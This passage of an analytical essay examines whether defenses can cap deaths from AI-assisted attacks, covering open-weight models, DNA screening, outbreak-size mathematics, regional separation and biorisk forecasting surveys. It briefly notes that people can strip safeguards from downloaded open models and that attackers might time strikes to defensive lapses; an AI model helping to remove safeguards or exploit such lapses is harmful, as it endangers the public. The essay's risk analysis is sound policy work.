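The value of a lead depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have an equal one, and patches take two weeks to write. An online service that installs patches within a day can use almost the whole lead. Among hospitals that take an average of 491 days to install a patch, only about 29% would have installed it before attackers caught up, even if developers found the flaw on the first day. In biology, six months is long enough to update DNA screening software but probably too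 short to build a vaccine factory.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shorten the lead and make it harder to control. A company can watch how people use a model on its own computers and cut off abusers. It can do neither once people have their own copies, which they can also modify to remove the safeguards. The Atlantic Council update therefore concludes that company safeguards are not sufficient, however well they work. Anthropic predicted in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

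Closed models may stay ahead of open ones indefinitely without keeping defenders safe. An attacker needs only a model good enough for the job, and once an open model reaches that level, a better closed model can't take the ability away. The closed model can still help defenders find the remaining flaws or recognize a new pathogen. The lead helps most where defenders can quickly turn better analysis into protection, which is easier in software than in medicine.

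Open models also help some defenders. A volunteer maintainer or a health agency in a poor country may not qualify for special access. Anthropic acknowledges that generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws. Restricting every capable model would deprive these defenders of useful tools, while some attackers would obtain the models anyway.

In biology, controls on physical materials work whichever AI model an attacker uses. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. A legal requirement would close the gap left by suppliers that don't screen, at least in the countries that adopt it. Screening would also have to get better at catching sequences redesigned by AI.

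## Whether defense can cap the death toll

Screening DNA orders and speeding up vaccines make a catastrophe less likely, but neither limits how many people one attack can kill. Deaths are hardest to cap when the weapon is a contagious pathogen, which can spread from a handful of cases to millions. The most promising approach is to keep the reproduction number, R, below 1 wherever the disease could spread.

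### How an R below 1 limits an outbreak

One introduced case leads on average to R cases in the next round of infection, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds add up to a finite total:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average outbreak therefore has 2 cases at an R of 0.5 and 10 at an R of 0.9.

Individual outbreaks vary widely around this average. Antal and Krapivsky (2012), in *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages*, derive how likely each size is from a simple model. At each step, an infected person either infects somebody new, with probability R/(1 + R), or recovers, with probability 1/(1 + R). The outbreak ends when nobody is still infected. For large n, the probability that exactly n people catch the disease is about

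(1 + R)/(4R√π) × n^(−3/2) × e^(−n/ξ), where ξ = 1/[2 ln(1 + R) − ln(4R)]

The power-law term n^(−3/2) shrinks slowly as n grows. The exponential term has little effect up to about ξ cases but shrinks very fast after that, so ξ is roughly the largest size outbreaks reach. As R approaches 1, ξ grows without limit, and at exactly 1 only the power law remains.

The number of people currently infected behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time. When R is 1, the game is fair. Most gamblers soon go broke, but a few have long winning streaks, and these produce the power law. When R is below 1, the odds are against the gambler. Luck can still matter more than the odds in a short game, but not in a long one. The table gives results for a very large population.

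| R | Average number of cases | Cutoff, ξ | Chance of more than 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 8 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 360 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 40,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 | no finite average | none | 1.8% |

At an R of 0.9, the chance of more than 10,000 cases is far below one in a trillion. That is a cap in practice, although even an R of 0.5 sets no absolute maximum.

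The cutoff is higher if a few people cause most of the infections. The average stays the same, but large clusters, though still rare, become more common. With R at 0.9, the formula in *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* gives a cutoff of about 360 cases if 53% of infected people infect nobody, and about 1,900 if 79% do.

A small drop in protection can remove the cap. Suppose a pathogen starts with an R of 3. Defenses that prevent 70% of infections bring R down to 0.9, and the average outbreak has ten cases. If they prevent only 63%, R is about 1.1. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky's *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* explains that when R is above 1, an outbreak that takes off infects a share r of the population, where r = 1 − e^(−R × r). At an R of 1.1, that is about 18%, or 60 million people in the United States.

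Many introductions would still die out by luck. If an outbreak starts with n cases and R is above 1, the chance that it dies out is 1/Rⁿ, according to *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*. At an R of 1.1, that chance is 91% for a single case but less than 1% for 50. Luck may therefore have helped defenders with natural outbreaks, but they can't count on it after an attack, which could infect many people at once.

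The cap also depends on the number of people, m, who are infectious when the defenses start working. The total number of cases averages m/(1 − R), so the toll grows in proportion to the size of the attack, much as it does with a chemical. At an R of 0.9, an attack that infects 10,000 people leads to about 100,000 cases. But if defenders act only after an alarm, m includes everyone infected before they act. With 340,000 infectious Americans, the total would be 680,000 at an R of 0.5 and 3.4 million at 0.9. Air filters that run all the time keep m small, unlike respirators that still have to be handed out from a warehouse.

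None of this would work against mirror bacteria that multiply outdoors. Even with an ordinary pathogen, gaps in respirator use could keep R above 1.

### Why a defense that sometimes fails is not a cap

Suppose a defense usually holds R well below 1 but fails completely with probability e. For any death toll x that is too large to occur while the defense works,

P(more than x deaths with the defense) = e × P(more than x deaths without it)

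The defense makes all the largest death tolls rarer by the same factor, so the far tail of the distribution keeps its shape and the worst attack is still as deadly as before. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a release that would kill more than a million people if nothing stopped it. If 5% of these releases get past the defense (e = 5%), the annual chance of a toll that large falls to 0.1%. Over a century, the chance is about 10%, compared with 87% without the defense.

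The next table compares this defense with a true cap of 5 million deaths. It assumes that attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, as in the rough estimate for biological and chemical terrorism.

| Annual chance of more than | No defense | Defense that fails 5% of the time | Cap of 5 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 million deaths | 0.67% | 0.03% | 0% |
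| 100 million deaths | 0.22% | 0.01% | 0% |

If no attack could kill more than a billion people, either defense would cut the average from about 1.4 million deaths a year to about 70,000. A government that looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer either one, although only the cap rules out a death toll of 10 million.

The calculation assumes that the defense fails at random. But attackers may wait until they can see that stocks have expired or that a monitoring program has lost its funding. If half of them do, and the rest strike at random, the effective failure rate rises from 5% to 52.5%, and the chance of a severe release getting through over a century is about 65%.

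It would also be hard to show that e is as low as 5%. A defense would have to pass 59 independent tests in a row to rule out a higher failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Engineers can test a filter that many times, but not a country's whole response to a pandemic.

In October 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) described the case of a technician at a Siberian laboratory who had died of plague. The forecasting team Sentinel expected containment to work and put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months at 0.7%, with a range from 0.1% to 2%. Nobody had reported further cases, officials had quickly isolated the technician's contacts, and antibiotics can usually contain plague. But the forecasters could not rule out a much larger toll, because the strain might be resistant to antibiotics or the technician might have died of a different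 disease.

Many defenses fail only partially, and a partial defense is still worth having even though it doesn't cap the death toll by itself. If a defense lowers R from 3 to 1.5, the outbreak still grows, but it eventually infects about 58% of people instead of 94%. It also grows more slowly. With five days between rounds of infection, going from one new case per round to a million takes about 170 days instead of 63. That could be enough time for a vaccine to arrive if it takes the 130 days that the RAND plan assumes.

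The number of attempts matters too. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders because physical defenses improve more slowly than computing. If they are right and the annual chance of a severe release doubles, defenders have to halve e to keep the risk the same. A cap on deaths per event would still hold, but the country would suffer more of these smaller events.

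### Keeping one region's failure from spreading

Defenders may be able to limit the toll even when a defense fails completely, as long as it fails in only one place. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky's model assumes that everyone can meet everyone else, so the size of the population limits the outbreak. When R is above 1, the largest outbreaks grow in proportion to the population, and splitting it into ten equal, separate parts cuts the worst outbreak from a single release to a tenth the size. At an R of exactly 1, they find that the largest outbreaks grow only as the population to the power of two-thirds, which is on the order of 4 million cases for 8 billion people.

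Defense can keep an outbreak mostly within one region even though real regions are never fully separate. Suppose a country has ten regions of 10 million people each. The defense fails in one, where R rises to 1.5 and about 5.8 million people catch the disease. If one in 100 of them carries it to another region, and the other nine regions hold R at 0.5, the 58,000 imported cases lead to about 116,000 cases in those nine. The total is about 5.9 million. If the defense failed in all ten regions, the total would be about 58 million.

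Travelers from the failing region carry the infection to the other nine. If each of these has an independent 5% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that they all hold and less than a 1% chance that three or more fail. The average total is then roughly 8.5 million cases. But if the same cause makes every region fail, the other nine will fail when the first does, even if each region's own chance of failing is only 5%.

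Shared supplies can create this kind of common cause. In February 2020, the CDC sent COVID-19 test kits with a faulty component to laboratories across the United States, and many laboratories could not use the kits for about three weeks. South Korea was buying tests from several companies, so one bad design could not have stopped its testing. Regions that rely on the same filter factory face a similar danger, even if each has its own stockpile, because they will all need replacements at once.

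A shared design can fail everywhere because of a flaw that testing missed, such as a respirator seal that deteriorates in storage. Likewise, if every region follows one national agency and that agency dismisses an early alarm, they all respond weeks late. Separate authorities can make different mistakes, though some will do worse than a good national agency would have.

COVID-19 offers some evidence that separation can work. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, and by the end of 2021 it had recorded about ten COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with about 2,500 per million in the United States. By then New Zealand had vaccinated most adults. But New Zealand is a remote island country that had some warning, and controlling who enters a region in the middle of a continent would be much harder.

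Cremades (2026) describes a survey of emerging global risks in the journal *One Earth* and lists fragile, interdependent supply chains and institutions that can't coordinate among the shared causes of catastrophic risks. The collapse of trade networks after the loss of major hubs ranked eleventh among the survey's 15 issues. The ranking reflects experts' judgments and doesn't measure how often regional defenses fail together, but it is a reason to check whether apparently separate defenses depend on the same port or factory.

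Regions can reduce these shared weaknesses by buying from different suppliers and keeping some stocks locally, while still exchanging warnings and test results. This costs more than one national contract and gives up part of the saving from shared pools of spares. The extra cost makes most sense for equipment that would take months to replace.

### What the forecasts measure

No one has directly measured how far defenses reduce the largest death tolls, so the available numbers are mostly forecasts. The largest survey on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%.

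That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk.

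These results can't show whether defense can cap the toll. The safeguards work before a release, so they affect how often epidemics start, not how large they grow. The survey's main question also has only one threshold. In the comparison of a failing defense with a cap, a forecast for tolls above a million would show a twentyfold benefit from the failing defense and none from the cap. To distinguish the two, forecasters would need to estimate the chances of epidemics of several sizes, with and without containment. Containment would lower their estimates to nearly zero above some size if they expected a cap, or by a similar factor at every large size if they expected a defense that sometimes fails.

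Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows that the expected death toll depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply that an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths would kill an average of 1 million to 4.5 million people. Excluding the small chance of more than 100 million deaths lowers those averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the history of natural ones implies. Righetti suggests that a virus capable of killing that many people may be much harder to design on purpose. But that would be a limit on attackers' abilities, which could change without any failure of defense.

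Later evidence is a reason to treat all these numbers with caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI models from mid-2025 would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

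After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said the estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their definition included outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage but killed fewer than 100,000 people.

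Forecasters have erred in the other direction about AI itself, by underestimating its progress. In the 2025 survey, most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast would then have put the risk at 1.5%, but the later group started at 0.3%. That group had different members, who may have allowed for safeguards, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a conditional forecast as a measurement.

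A 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants produced a similar surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at 38 questions whose answers had become known. Top generalists had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Combining the forecasts made them considerably more accurate, which is a reason to prefer medians to any one expert's view. But people who did well on short-term questions held no consistent view of long-term risk, so we can't use their record to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

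In September 2026, the institute began publishing AI models' forecasts for several levels of harm (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The models' median forecast was an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, about twice the 4.2% that a panel of experts gave on a similar question. These figures cover catastrophes of every kind, not just attacks. The forecasts for human-caused epidemics count illness and economic damage as well as deaths, so they don't yet give the death toll at each level. Forecasting several levels is still the right way to detect a cap, especially if the institute also asks how containment would change the forecast for each level.

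### What limits the toll in each kind of attack

The table compares what would limit the deaths from one attack and how that limit could fail.

| Attack | What sets the upper limit | What could lower it | How the lower limit could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | The number of susceptible people in contact with one another, and the share of infected people who die | An R below 1, or separate regions | Protection slips in many places at once |
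| Chemical | The amount released and the number of people within reach | Smaller stocks near homes | Attackers make their own agent or strike many places |
| Power or water | The number of people on the connected network and the length of the outage | Networks that can split, spare parts and local backup | The attack destroys more equipment than crews can replace |

The firmest cap on deaths is a limit on how much of a chemical a site stores, because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in time. By the official count, the 40 tonnes that leaked in Bhopal killed about 3,800 people. If deaths fell in proportion to the amount, a leak of 4 tonnes would have killed about 380. The actual toll would also depend on the wind and where people were, but a site that stores only 4 tonnes cannot leak more than that, even if every alarm and valve fails.

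The limit on deaths from a pathogen can be even lower if defenders hold R well below 1, but it is far less secure because it depends on what millions of people do for months. If protection fails everywhere, only the number of people who can catch the disease and the share of them it kills limit the death toll.

In attacks on power and water, the death toll depends most on how long the outage lasts. The 2003 blackout caused an estimated 90 extra deaths in New York City in roughly a day, or about 11 per million residents. At the same rate, a blackout of the entire United States would cause about 3,800 deaths a day, or 380,000 in 100 days. The toll of a long blackout would probably be higher, because the daily death rate would rise as supplies ran out.

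Separation can also limit blackouts, but it makes outside help harder to get. Texas has its own grid with only small links to its neighbors, so a collapse there in February 2021 would probably not have spread across the country. But those links also limited how much power Texas could import during the freeze. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, the lines to France disconnected to contain the collapse, then carried power for the restart. A region that closes its border to a disease likewise needs a way to bring in vaccines, filters and food.
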